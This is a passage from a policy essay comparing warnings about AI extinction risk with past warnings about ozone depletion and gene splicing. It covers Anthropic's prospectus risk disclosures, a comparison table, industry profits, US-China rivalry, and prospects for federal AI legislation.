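Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Prospectuses typically list every risk the company's lawyers can identify, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Disclosing the risk protects the company from shareholders who might later complain that it was hidden.

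An executive who expects to be sued for warning about AI may decide to say less.

### The AI case on the six points

The table sets AI extinction beside the two warnings that led most clearly to rules.

| | AI extinction | Ozone loss | Gene splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when scientists spoke | Some for the early steps, almost none for the last | Laboratory chemistry, but no measured loss | Very little |
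| Stated uncertainty | Often no number, and no range that experts share | A published range, 2 to 20% in 1976 | Admitted guesswork, with a promise to review it |
| Who spoke | Insiders, some of whom profit from AI | University chemists | Researchers delaying their own work |
| Remedy | A pause, a ban, audits, or nothing specific | An end to CFCs in spray cans | A delay to two types of experiment |
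| Opposition | The White House, some AI companies and sceptical scientists | CFC makers | A few colleagues |
| Policy that followed | Disclosure laws and voluntary promises | More than the first request | Roughly what they asked for |

The AI warnings are weakest on the fourth point, the remedy. The remedy for ozone depletion was obvious, but people who accept the AI warnings disagree about whether to stop development, slow it down, test more, or have a careful company build advanced AI first. Officials can choose the least demanding of these and say they heeded the warnings.

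The number of producers differs less than it first appears, because the six companies that signed the accord include most of the leading American developers. Governments could regulate those six about as easily as they regulated CFC makers. But other companies, including Chinese ones, are only months behind, and the British MPs worried about models that anyone can download, which a developer can't recall once people have copied them. The NIH could stop most American gene splicing by withholding grants, whereas private investors pay for advanced AI.

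Profits are a much larger obstacle to limiting AI than they were to phasing out CFCs. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Anthropic's prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and a company that stopped building advanced AI would have nothing comparable to sell. An agreement like the Montreal Protocol would also require China and the United States to limit a technology that each thinks may determine which of them is stronger, and to verify each other's compliance.

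Biologists accepted the NIH guidelines, and CFC makers accepted a treaty, partly because they feared something worse. AI companies could soon accept regulation for the same reason. They now face different laws in different states, lawsuits, and bills to ban their most ambitious work, so a single national law might look attractive by comparison, especially if it overrode state laws. An earlier draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won the midterms. The party made gains in November, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks that a federal standard and tougher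 oversight are possible.
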